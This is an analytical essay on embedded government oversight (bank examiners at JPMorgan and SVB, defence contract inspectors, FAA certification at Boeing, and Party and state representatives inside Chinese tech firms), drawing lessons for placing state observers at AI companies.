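The portfolio got less attention than the number of examiners on site suggests. Only about ten of the 65 covered trading, and they spent most of their time on the investment bank, which held more assets. The OCC considered the investment office low risk. None of the examiners responsible for it specialised in derivatives until about April 2012. The OCC had derivatives specialists in London, where the traders worked, but never asked them to examine the office. JPMorgan's executives could also be intimidating. The examiner-in-charge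 recalled that they once shouted at examiners and called them "stupid".

### Silicon Valley Bank

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) knew about many of its weaknesses well before it failed. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the bank's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money if they doubted the bank. It had invested much of their money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

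On 8 March 2023 the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take out over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve had been the main federal supervisor of both the bank and its parent. In April 2023 it published a review of its own work, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. That count excludes four consumer protection findings. The table groups the 31 by subject, using the review's list.

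| Subject | Open findings | Date of the oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems, access and data | 13 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity (having enough cash to pay depositors) | 6 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | August 2021 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 | February 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | June 2022 |
| Interest rates | 1 | November 2022 |
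| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

The ratings were slow to reflect these problems. Examiners rated the bank satisfactory overall every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity strong. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes a supervisory letter, written as the parent company approached $100 billion in assets, in which examiners again found its management satisfactory despite including two Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs) on basic credit controls.

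In 2021 the parent company moved into the Fed's programme for firms with at least $100 billion in assets, and the San Francisco Reserve Bank began building a new, larger team. That November the team issued six findings on liquidity. It also considered rating the company's governance deficient, but the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. Officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence to overturn that rating, and they did not downgrade the company until August 2022.

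A deficient rating normally led to an enforcement action, so supervisors began to draft a memorandum of understanding. Several offices had to contribute, and they discussed whether to wait for the results of further examinations. The memorandum was still a draft after more than seven months, and the bank failed before receiving it. Supervisors had told the company in 2021 to expect an earlier memorandum about its computer systems, but they dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

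Meanwhile the parent company had been failing its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Its managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less cautious assumptions. According to the Federal Reserve, the shortfall broke a federal regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted that it was an "operational" matter. In December 2022 the team sent senior officials a memo that identified liquidity as the company's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already moved $49 billion out that year.

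Supervisors understood the interest rate problem less well. The company had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers lowered the measured risk by changing a modelling assumption about how long depositors would stay, much as JPMorgan's investment office had done with its new model. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in three successive annual examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The Fed's inspector general concluded in Federal Reserve OIG (2023) that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's investments.

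The Fed's review gave several reasons for the slow response. Between 2016 and 2022 the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3%. In 2018 the Board raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed stricter supervision of SVB's parent by at least three years. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. The Board did not detect the problem in its annual checks, and in 2022 it gave the San Francisco Reserve Bank its top rating for supervising large firms.

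The main failure at JPMorgan was that the examiners had the breach reports but did not realise what the traders were doing, much as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had read about corrosion without recognising its significance. SVB's supervisors had already written down many of the bank's weaknesses, and the main failure was not acting on them, so wider access rights would have made little difference. It would probably have helped more to give the supervisors firm deadlines, or to let them impose a penalty without first getting several offices to agree.

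Each case also involved the other's failure to some extent. The OCC did not follow up its 2010 finding at JPMorgan, and SVB's supervisors underestimated how quickly its depositors could leave. Observers at an AI company could have both problems. They might receive thousands of evaluation logs without noticing the important one, or they might report a serious weakness to an agency that keeps asking for more proof while the company trains its next model.

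### Whether supervision makes banks safer

Failures like these attract investigations, but nobody investigates a bank that stayed solvent because an examiner objected to a risky loan. Comparing banks can also mislead, because large or troubled banks get more examiners, so a bank with many examiners may look risky even if they are making it safer. Two studies found ways to avoid this problem.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks across the 12 Federal Reserve districts. A bank of a given size may be among the five largest in one district but rank much lower in another. Records of supervisors' working hours showed that the top-ranked banks in a district received more attention, even after the researchers controlled for size, complexity and risk. The researchers then matched these top-ranked banks with similar ones that ranked lower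 in their own districts.

The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits, which is evidence against the common complaint that close supervision holds banks back. The very largest banks rank near the top wherever they are based, so there are no similar, lower-ranked banks to compare them with. The result therefore applies best to banks smaller than JPMorgan.

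*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies thrifts, savings institutions that traditionally made home loans. In 1983 the federal thrift regulator moved one of its district offices from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of the 48 supervisory staff moved, and the district, which included Texas, lacked adequate supervision until the regulator rebuilt the office. Federal rules had not changed and the move was unrelated to how risky the thrifts were, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare the district's thrifts with those in other districts.

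Thrifts in the affected district grew faster and put more money into risky property lending, and more of them later failed. The 1986 collapse in oil prices hurt the Texas economy, which makes the failures harder to interpret than the earlier risk-taking. Still, the study is a fairly direct test of what happens when the rules stay in place but the people who check compliance leave.

Both studies measured the amount of supervision, not where the examiners sat. They support paying for enough experienced staff but do not show that placing examiners inside the bank adds anything. The benefit of more supervision could also be smaller at AI companies, since bank examiners can draw on long experience of how loans go bad.

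### Narrower supervision since 2025

American regulators have been cutting back and refocusing bank supervision. In March 2025 the OCC revised its handbook to remove references to reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. Critics had argued that the concept was too subjective and let examiners push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers.

In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting MRAs to violations of banking law and practices that could do material financial harm. The Fed told its examiners that autumn to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and paperwork. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Board by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026.

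Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, has led the changes at the Fed. By June 2026 she had finished reorganising the supervision unit around core financial risks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) describes a further restructuring that she announced in October. The Fed is grouping supervision into five regions, each with one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. A single regional leader might shorten the kind of discussion that delayed action on SVB, but the higher thresholds could leave another fast-growing bank under lighter supervision for too long.

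Supporters of the changes say that examiners have buried banks in minor findings and missed the risks that cause failures. The SVB list partly supports them, since 13 of the 31 open findings were about computer systems and data and only one was about interest rates. Bowman also commissioned a new report on SVB's failure. She said in September that its early results support new reporting practices for supervisors (Campbell 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

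Banks also complain that findings stay open too long. The Fed's inspector general found that staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved problems (Campbell, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, July 2026). If such delays are common, the number of open findings is only a rough measure of a bank's current problems.

Barr and other critics fear that smaller teams with a narrower remit will find it harder to act before a bank's losses appear. The 2023 review described staff holding back because they felt they needed more evidence, and a stricter test for findings could make them more hesitant. In November 2025 the Fed also relaxed its rating rules, so that a large firm can still count as well managed with one "Deficient-1" rating, the number SVB's parent company had when it failed.

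The OCC's 2010 finding at JPMorgan would also have been harder to justify under the narrower approach, because it concerned paperwork in an office that the OCC considered low risk and that had not yet reported large losses.

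## Defence plants: government representatives who accept the product and guard its secrets

Government representatives in American weapons factories work for the customer, so they can refuse to accept a finished aircraft. If they do, the manufacturer normally has to wait for its money. This remedy is more direct than that of bank examiners, who write to a bank's managers when they find a problem, while the bank usually stays open.

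### Three separate jobs

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), part of the Defense Department, checks that goods match the contract and accepts or rejects them. It keeps staff inside the largest plants. At the big private shipyards, the Navy does this work through its own resident offices, the Supervisors of Shipbuilding.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks the costs that contractors bill to the government. Many defence contracts reimburse what a company spends, so the company could gain by billing for its lobbying, or for staff who were working on something else. DCAA's resident auditors at the largest contractors compare the bills with payroll and purchasing records and test the accounting systems. They advise a government contracting officer, who decides what to pay.

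The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks how companies protect classified information. Its representatives inspect periodically rather than being stationed at the plants, and they do some of their reviews remotely. They are not responsible for judging whether a product works or costs too much.

| Organisation | What its staff check | Presence | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
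| DCMA | Whether goods match the contract | In or near the plant | Refusing to accept the goods |
| Navy Supervisors of Shipbuilding | Construction, sea trials and contract terms | Offices at the major private yards | Demanding corrections and withholding some payments |
| DCAA | Costs and accounting systems | Resident at the largest contractors | Challenging a cost before the contracting officer |
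| DCSA | Protection of classified information | Periodic reviews | Invalidating or revoking the site's clearance for classified work |

### How the Navy accepts a ship

Manufacturers inspect their own products first. A standard contract clause, quoted in a DCMA presentation (2014), requires them to run an inspection system acceptable to the government and to offer only goods that have passed inspection. DCMA's specialists then examine products, review the manufacturing process and audit the company's quality system.

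For a warship this takes years. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2022), staff from the supervisor's office make tens of thousands of observations on each ship during construction. They might watch someone install a pipe, or compare a finished part with the drawings. If the work does not meet the contract, they can issue a corrective action request. The yard often fixes minor defects at once, while critical ones go to more senior people in the Navy and the company. DCMA checks parts at suppliers' factories for the Navy.

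The ship then goes to sea for builder's trials, where the supervisor's inspectors look for remaining defects. A separate Navy body, the Board of Inspection and Survey, then runs the acceptance trials. Its inspectors star the worst defects, those that could seriously weaken the ship's ability to do its job or the crew's ability to run it safely. The yard has to correct every starred defect unless the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, waives it. The board recommends whether to accept the ship, and the Chief of Naval Operations decides.

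The board's inspectors told GAO that the defects they found at this stage were seldom a surprise, because the supervisors' staff had already found many of them. But the supervisors, who had watched the ship being built, did not have to report to the Chief of Naval Operations before the final decision. That has changed under new guiding principles, which the Navy gave GAO in July 2026. Supervisors now certify a ship's readiness when they recommend delivery.

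### How much force the customer has

Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays the agreed price once it accepts the goods, although it often makes payments as work progresses. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it pays the company's allowable costs even if the work is unfinished, so refusing acceptance has less effect. According to GAO, the Navy may not enforce some terms on trials and defects when costs on such a contract grow a lot.

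The Navy also needs the ships and has few places to buy them. Only Newport News Shipbuilding builds its aircraft carriers. The Navy has regularly accepted ships with serious defects, including a carrier whose faulty lifts made it hard to move weapons to the deck for more than four years after delivery. But it does sometimes refuse ships, and for most of 2021 it stopped accepting one type of Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship, because of a propulsion fault.

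Supervisors can withhold up to 5% of payments if one of a yard's business systems, such as accounting or purchasing, has significant deficiencies, and up to 10% if several do. The limit drops to 2% once the yard is carrying out an acceptable plan to fix them. Supervisors withheld about $63 million from five shipbuilders between May 2011 and early 2022, according to The Virginian-Pilot (2022). That is a small sum for an industry whose ships can cost billions of dollars each. One of the five, General Dynamics Electric Boat, took about two and a half years to resolve its deficiencies, and the supervisor took about another two and a half years to confirm that they were resolved.

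A government office in a shipyard does not guarantee access to the yard's data. In 2010 the Navy wrote a quality standard for its shipbuilding contracts that would have required yards to give the government electronic access to their quality data and to answer corrective action requests within 21 days, or seven for safety problems. GAO examined the contracts for 12 ships and found that none included the standard and ten did not provide the electronic access. Officials could not give a specific reason. As of August 2026 the Navy had still not shown that it was including consistent quality requirements in contracts.

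### Debris in the KC-46 tankers

The Air Force accepted its first KC-46 refuelling tanker from Boeing in January 2019 with a known fault in the camera system that crews use to guide the refuelling boom. Boeing had agreed to fix the fault later at its own expense. On 20 February DCMA stopped deliveries because of tools and other debris inside finished aircraft, where loose objects can cause damage long afterwards. Boeing's workers were supposed to sweep every tanker for debris during assembly, but according to an internal company memo, eight tools were found in aircraft that had already reached the delivery centre.

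Deliveries resumed on 11 March after Boeing agreed to a corrective plan, according to FlightGlobal. By then, the company was sweeping each tanker for debris five times on average. The Air Force was also increasing its own inspections on the tanker line and on the line for the 767, the airliner the tanker is based on (Host, 2019). On 23 March, the Air Force halted deliveries again because inspectors had found more debris.

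Officials needed no court order or new legal finding to refuse the tankers, and Boeing had good reason to respond because its fixed-price contract left it paying for cost overruns. But refusing an aircraft only keeps the defect from reaching the customer. Workers had already left the tools inside, and the government-approved plan had not solved the problem 12 days later, though some of the debris may have predated the plan.

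### Welds at Newport News

In September 2024 Boykin, the president of Newport News Shipbuilding, told employees in *Serious and Disappointing News to Share* that some welders had knowingly broken welding procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers. Boykin thanked the workers who had exposed this by reporting themselves or calling the company's hotline. Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro learned of it on 24 September. On 3 October he told Congress that 26 ships had faulty welds, including three already in service, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The Navy considered the three safe to operate because the welds were not on critical parts.

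That December, Fabey reported in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed* that investigations had found about two dozen of the yard's 1,700 welders had heated the metal too briefly before welding it, or not at all. Preheating helps to prevent cracks as the metal cools.

The Navy had a resident supervisor at Newport News, and supervisors track welding at every yard, but workers were the ones who reported the faulty welds. A finished weld can look the same whether or not the welder heated the metal first, so an inspector has to watch the work or hear from someone who did. The Navy also depended on the company to pass on the workers' reports. *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024) noted that Boykin did not reveal when the first worker came forward or how long the company then took to tell the Navy. Del Toro responded by sending more Navy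 experts to work at the yard.

### Guarding classified work

DCSA is responsible for far more sites than it can visit. In 2025 it had 479 industrial security staff and more than 12,500 cleared facilities to oversee, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Defence Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. The agency completed 4,634 reviews in 2025, and according to GAO it does less than 40% of the inspections it should. DCSA officials said that for each year a review was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities.

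The agency therefore relies heavily on companies to report on themselves. Contractors reported most of the 815 security violations it had on record in 2025, which typically involved classified information ending up on an unclassified computer system. The plan DCSA preferred in 2023 for closing the gap would have added 436 field staff and managers. By September 2025 its superiors at the Pentagon had not adopted any version of the plan, and they told GAO that the plan lacked supporting data.

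The agencies that check products (DCMA) and costs (DCAA) may also have fewer staff. The Defense Department's 2026 budget request had about 48,400 fewer civilian posts than the year before, a 5.9% cut, LexBlog reported. GAO's review of the department's cuts discusses both agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). DCAA already uses private accounting firms for some audits. GAO noted in May 2025 that the department's inspector general had questioned the quality of the firms' work and that DCAA had defended it.

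The government has more say over a company's board when the company is foreign-owned. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and it may not get one if a foreign owner could influence it. The usual solution is an agreement that limits the owner's role. Under a special security agreement, the owner can keep a representative on the board, but outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives. The outside directors must be US citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has to approve them.

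A proxy agreement is stricter. The owner hands its voting rights to approved US citizens, called proxy holders, who run the company largely without the owner's involvement. The owner still has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business. Under either agreement, board members with security clearances form a government security committee, which oversees the protection of classified information and reports to DCSA every year.

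These directors and proxy holders are not quite embedded state observers, because the company pays them and they owe it the ordinary duties of a board member. But they hold their seats only with the government's approval, and they see board papers that a visiting inspector would not. They are responsible for keeping secrets from the foreign owner, but not for checking whether the company's products are safe.

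### Boeing employees who check for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft factories as a regulator, not a customer. An airliner needs an airworthiness certificate whoever buys it, so the FAA's power does not depend on government spending. Military buyers can also use the FAA's work. Defence purchasing rules in *Subpart 246.4* require the contract office to make sure a manufacturer has any FAA certificates it needs before the government accepts the product.

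An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing it is the last stage of production. The Boeing employees who issue these certificates for the FAA belong to what FAA (2026) calls "an independent group within the company". The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults.

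FAA inspectors were issuing the final certificates for the 737 MAX when a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight on 5 January 2024. The crew landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had left off the bolts that hold the plug in place, according to preliminary findings that KGW reported. Having the FAA do the final check instead of Boeing did not prevent the accident, because the mistake happened earlier and the cabin wall then covered it.

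The FAA grounded 171 aircraft, stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and, from February 2024, put more inspectors in the Renton factory, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. In a special audit in January and February 2024, the agency recorded 23 examples of employees who had not followed a process or were not proficient in it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) published that figure and a May 2024 Boeing survey in which only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

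The FAA was already doing more audits than its rules required, but it was not choosing them well. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General judged its methods ineffective in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). AIN (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to decide where to look and did not require inspectors to review Boeing's detailed checks of the first parts from a production process. The FAA had also not shown how it would resolve claims that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, according to Anchorage Daily News (2024).

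By 2026 the FAA had given back much of what it had taken from Boeing. After the accident it had capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, once inspectors had reviewed the production lines, according to Fortune (2025). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the cap reached 47 in the summer of 2026.

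Starting on 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA found comparable production quality whichever did the checking, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models. The comparison is useful but limited, because Boeing's staff knew that government inspectors would be checking similar aircraft the following week, which may have made them more careful. The results would also have been similar if both Boeing and the FAA had missed hidden defects.

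The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time at earlier stages of production, where the door plug mistake happened. It is still unclear whether they use that time well. In November 2026 the inspector general began a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

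### A contractor with other customers

Only some of this leverage would exist at an AI company that sells to the military but earns most of its revenue elsewhere. The military could refuse to accept a model, but the company could still sell it to everyone else and use it internally. Boeing had no other buyer for a rejected tanker, and Newport News has none for an aircraft carrier.

Withholding money would not hurt an AI company much either. If a company earned 5% of its revenue from the military, holding back a tenth of those payments would delay 0.5% of its revenue. The government might also do less checking, because agencies that buy commercial products generally rely on the seller's own quality system and have little reason to audit the costs behind a market price.

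DCSA would have more leverage, since the company could not do classified work without a clearance. But the agency's reviews cover classified information and the systems that hold it, so they would normally exclude a training run on the company's ordinary computers, even if that run produced the model that the military later bought. The foreign-ownership agreements reach further into a company, but they apply only if it wants a clearance and has a foreign owner with enough influence to worry the government. AI models have no equivalent of the FAA's certificate, and creating one would require legal authority over firms that are not contractors.

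In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) consider how the government could use its purchasing to improve AI companies' security. The government would authorise developers for federal use if they met security standards. Outside assessors would audit the developers periodically, and the government could later withdraw the authorisation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect this to achieve less than standards backed by legislation, because developers could avoid the requirements by not selling to the government. Stricter standards would give developers more reason not to sell to it.

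A military contract could still reveal a good deal about a company's other work. After the debris incidents, the Air Force inspected the 767 airliner line as well as the tanker line, because problems in one could end up in the other. Similarly, a military AI model may come from the same training run as the public version. To get that run's checkpoints and evaluation results, the government would have to require them in the contract, which the Navy failed to do with its shipyards' quality data. The company would also have to want the contract enough to agree.

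## China: Party organisations, state directors and officials inside technology firms

The Chinese authorities can put people inside a technology company without being its customer. They use four main channels: Communist Party organisations among the staff, state-appointed directors, police posts, and liaison officials from local government. Alibaba, which now develops some of China's leading AI models, has had at least three of the four. Officials created all four for other purposes, before today's AI models existed.

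In China the Party decides policy and the ministries carry it out. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, reports directly to the Party leadership. Someone who answers to a Party committee can therefore be an embedded state observer without holding a government post.

| Channel | Legal basis | Earliest known date | Who chooses the person | What the person can see | Formal power |
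|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | Company Law and Party constitution | 1994, in the first Company Law | Party members at the firm, or a higher Party body | Whatever their ordinary job allows, plus some management meetings | None over daily management |
| Special management share | 2017 rules on internet news, plus the company's charter | About 2015 | The state shareholder | Board business of one subsidiary | A board vote, sometimes a veto |
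| Police post | Police powers; rules from 2018 cover inspections | 2010 | The police | Unclear | Ordinary police powers |
| Liaison official | A local government decision | 2019 in Hangzhou, earlier elsewhere | The local government | Probably what the company chooses to share | None |

### Party organisations

The Company Law has covered Party organisations since its first version took effect in 1994. Article 19 (now Article 18), as reproduced in China Daily's *Companies Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), requires companies to have Party organisations, in line with the Party's constitution, and to provide "the necessary conditions" for their activities. The article does not mention a board seat or a right to see documents.

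*"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (Ma, 2024) describes the Party documents that set out the rules for these organisations. A firm with at least three Party members should have a branch, and one with more than 100 should have a committee. Under the Party's constitution, their tasks in private firms include carrying out Party policy, supervising the firm's compliance with the law and promoting its "healthy development". Members normally elect the leaders, but a Party document from 2000 lets higher Party bodies appoint them when the conditions for an election are not yet in place. It is unclear what those conditions are.

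According to Party figures from 2021, all 722 internet companies that regulators considered important had Party organisations, and the companies' own senior managers led 76.7% of these organisations. These managers are in a similar position to the Boeing employees who issue certificates for the FAA, but they have no power to withhold a certificate. Ma notes that Party organisations have no decision-making power over a private firm's daily management, although in 2012 the Party leadership suggested that firms invite the Party secretary to important meetings.

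In the internet industry, Party organisations report to local Party committees led by the local branch of the CAC. A Party secretary can pass on employees' complaints or warn of a problem before a regulator hears of it. Nobody outside the Party sees these reports, so researchers know much more about who receives them than about what they contain.

It is much easier to show that Party organisations exist. Ma searched for them at the 100 leading internet companies of 2020, of which 89 were private. At least 76 of the private companies had one, and 57 of those set up their first in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping became Party leader. The 13 private companies without a public sign of one were mostly lower in the ranking and rarely provided content to the public. One of them, the games company Kunlun, earned 70% of its revenue abroad.

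The search relied on company websites and news reports, so it could not show how active each organisation was. Ma also argues that Party organisations increasingly influence appointments, and cites a games company where 46% of senior managers were Party members. That figure is weak evidence of such influence, because ambitious managers may join the Party for their own reasons.

### Special management shares

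A special management share gives the state a seat on the board of a subsidiary. A state-owned body buys a small stake, usually 1%, and the company changes the subsidiary's charter to give the new shareholder extra rights. Journalists often call these stakes "golden shares", after an older arrangement in which one special share can outvote all the others.

The policy began with online media. In 2016 the business magazine Caixin reported that popular video sites would soon have to sell between 1% and 10% of their shares to a state-owned company, according to Global Voices' *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (2016). That year the media regulator advised state buyers to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. Rules issued in 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, required a "special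 management share system" for internet news providers that met certain conditions and left the details to the CAC.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) summarises an essay by the media scholar Angela Xiao Wu, who argues that private platforms gave up some decisions to the state in return for streams of news data. The platforms needed the output of China's news media, in which the state still holds a majority.

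The microblogging company Weibo disclosed one of these deals to its investors. A state-linked company called WangTouTongDa invested in Weibo's subsidiary Weimeng in April 2020 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, according to Weibo's American filing, as NDTV reported. A later filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) showed that Weimeng, though small, held Weibo's licence to provide internet content, and that four employees owned the 99% of Weimeng that WangTouTongDa did not.

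The best-documented case is ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. In April 2021 three state bodies, one of them a fund connected to the CAC, together bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, for 2 million yuan. That price would value the whole subsidiary at only 200 million yuan (about $30 million), so the buyers were probably paying for influence rather than a share of the profits.

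The Financial Times obtained the subsidiary's charter and bylaws, and NZ Herald republished its account. The state shareholders could nominate one of three directors and chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervised online commentary. Wu gained a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters.

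Wu had much more power over content. The company needed Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor. Wu could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and could call a board meeting at any time. These powers covered ByteDance's Chinese media platforms, including the news app Jinri Toutiao and the video app Douyin. ByteDance said the subsidiary had no input into its global operations. Euronews (2021) reported that ByteDance had earlier told Reuters the subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms in China.

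There is less evidence about Alibaba. Business records show that an entity under the CAC's investment fund took 1% of a subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, on 4 January 2023, and that the subsidiary appointed a director called Zhou Mo. A mid-level CAC official had the same name, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were the same person. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser. The subsidiary's bylaws are not public, so Zhou's powers may differ from Wu's.

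Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* quotes the legal scholar Angela Zhang as saying that the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo's parent gave the government a director, vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say over content. Companies can still bargain over who gets the seat. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, wanted its stake to go to a government body in its home city of Shenzhen instead of the fund in Beijing, according to a person close to the company. Bilibili, a video company, was pushing for a buyer from Shanghai. They may have expected a local shareholder to be easier to deal with. That would be an early form of the capture that bank regulators worry about.

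### Police posts

Police officers have worked inside some Chinese internet companies since at least 2011, although many foreign journalists first heard of this in August 2015. That month the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, called for "cybersecurity police units" at important websites and internet companies. *China is making a massive new move to censor the Internet* (Chew, 2015) reported that the officers would look for crimes such as fraud and the "spreading of rumors". The ministry gave no timetable. Foreign Policy wrote that the host companies appeared to include Alibaba and Tencent, but this was an inference.

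China Media Project's *Putting China's Cyberpolice in Context* (2015) found nearly 50 earlier Chinese articles about such posts. The oldest was about a unit that opened in December 2010 at the provincial headquarters in Jinan of China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. Officers there were to direct the installation of security technology, investigate crimes and handle emergencies such as virus outbreaks. In 2011 a newspaper described units at several large web portals in Guangzhou, where police directed the companies' security staff in dealing with "harmful" information.

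These reports come from official or local newspapers, which had little reason to examine how the posts worked. They omit how many officers each company had and whether the officers could read private messages without a formal request. In 2015, China Media Project thought the posts were widespread and likely to expand. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but it does not show which companies have a post now.

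The police have a clearer legal basis for inspecting companies than for stationing officers inside them. The *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018), translated by DigiChina, cover inspections of internet service providers and of organisations that use networks. They draw on the Police Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and concern whether companies meet their cybersecurity duties.

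### Liaison officials

In September 2019 the city of Hangzhou said it would send officials to 100 local companies as "government affairs representatives". The city said they would improve communication and help companies with important projects, according to CNN's *China is sending government officials into companies like Alibaba and Geely* (2019). Horwitz noted that the announcement did not name the companies, but that state media reported Alibaba and the carmaker Geely were among them.

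Each company was to have one official for 12 months. Alibaba's official was Huang Xuefeng, from the city's data bureau, according to South China Morning Post's *China assigns officials to 100 companies in nation’s cradle of private enterprises*. Alibaba, which owned the newspaper at the time, said the official would be a "bridge" and would not interfere in its operations. The newspaper called the policy a charm offensive during a trade war. The city was also giving subsidies of 20 million yuan to companies with annual sales of at least 50 billion yuan.

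Other places had done this before. Tongcheng, a city in neighbouring Anhui province, had just sent 96 officials in its sixth such programme and told them not to interfere in corporate matters. Shanxi province had sent 15,000 Party officials to 5,400 companies in March 2019. Ma Liang, a professor at Renmin University, wrote that local governments use such postings to make up for inefficiencies in their own systems.

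The stated job of the officials in the Hangzhou posting was to speed up permits and collect complaints, and they seem to have been closer to account managers than to inspectors. Foreign reports tended to present the posting as a step towards state control. An official who spends a year dealing with one company will learn about it and could pass that information on, but there is no public record of what these officials reported to the city.

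### How much Party organisations influence decisions

More than 92% of China's 500 largest private companies have a Party organisation, according to Asia Times, so the dispute is about what these organisations do. Asia Times says most do little more than organise study sessions and social gatherings, but that this may be changing under Xi. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a small biotechnology company, has called its Party committee mainly symbolic.

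Some companies use their Party organisation to lobby the government. Ma found that having one can make bank loans easier to get and help a company's leaders join China's legislative and advisory bodies. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the cybersecurity company 360 Group, joined the national advisory body in 2018, seven years after the company set up its first Party organisation. In 2022 Zhou proposed that Chinese cities build digital security services of the kind 360 Group was well placed to sell.

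Company charters also suggest that some firms want to advertise their loyalty. In 2015 the Party began requiring state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) found that about 10% of listed state-owned companies had not done so by 2018, while nearly 6% of listed private companies had adopted such terms voluntarily. Private companies with politically connected directors or chief executives were most likely to do this, according to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. By 2022 nearly half of listed private companies mentioned the Party in their charters, but about four in five of those used only the standard wording from the Company Law.

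The evidence of real influence is strongest for content. Weibo set up a Party committee in 2015, under pressure from Party bodies in Beijing, and placed Party members in jobs moderating users' posts. At the internet company NetEase, the Party secretary is also a vice-president. During the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team guided by NetEase's Party committee checked the company's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions. A NetEase manager said in 2023 that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. That may be true, but the company also has a reason to play down the committee's influence, because it has American investors to reassure.

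Other writers see much tighter control. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* describes a huge effort since 2021 to restore the Party's authority across the economy. An opinion article in China Observers argues that Party organisations, golden shares and other pressure cast doubt on whether China's technology companies are truly independent. Both could be right about the overall balance of power even if Party and state representatives inside companies matter little, because a company that fears its regulators may do what the Party wants before those representatives ask.

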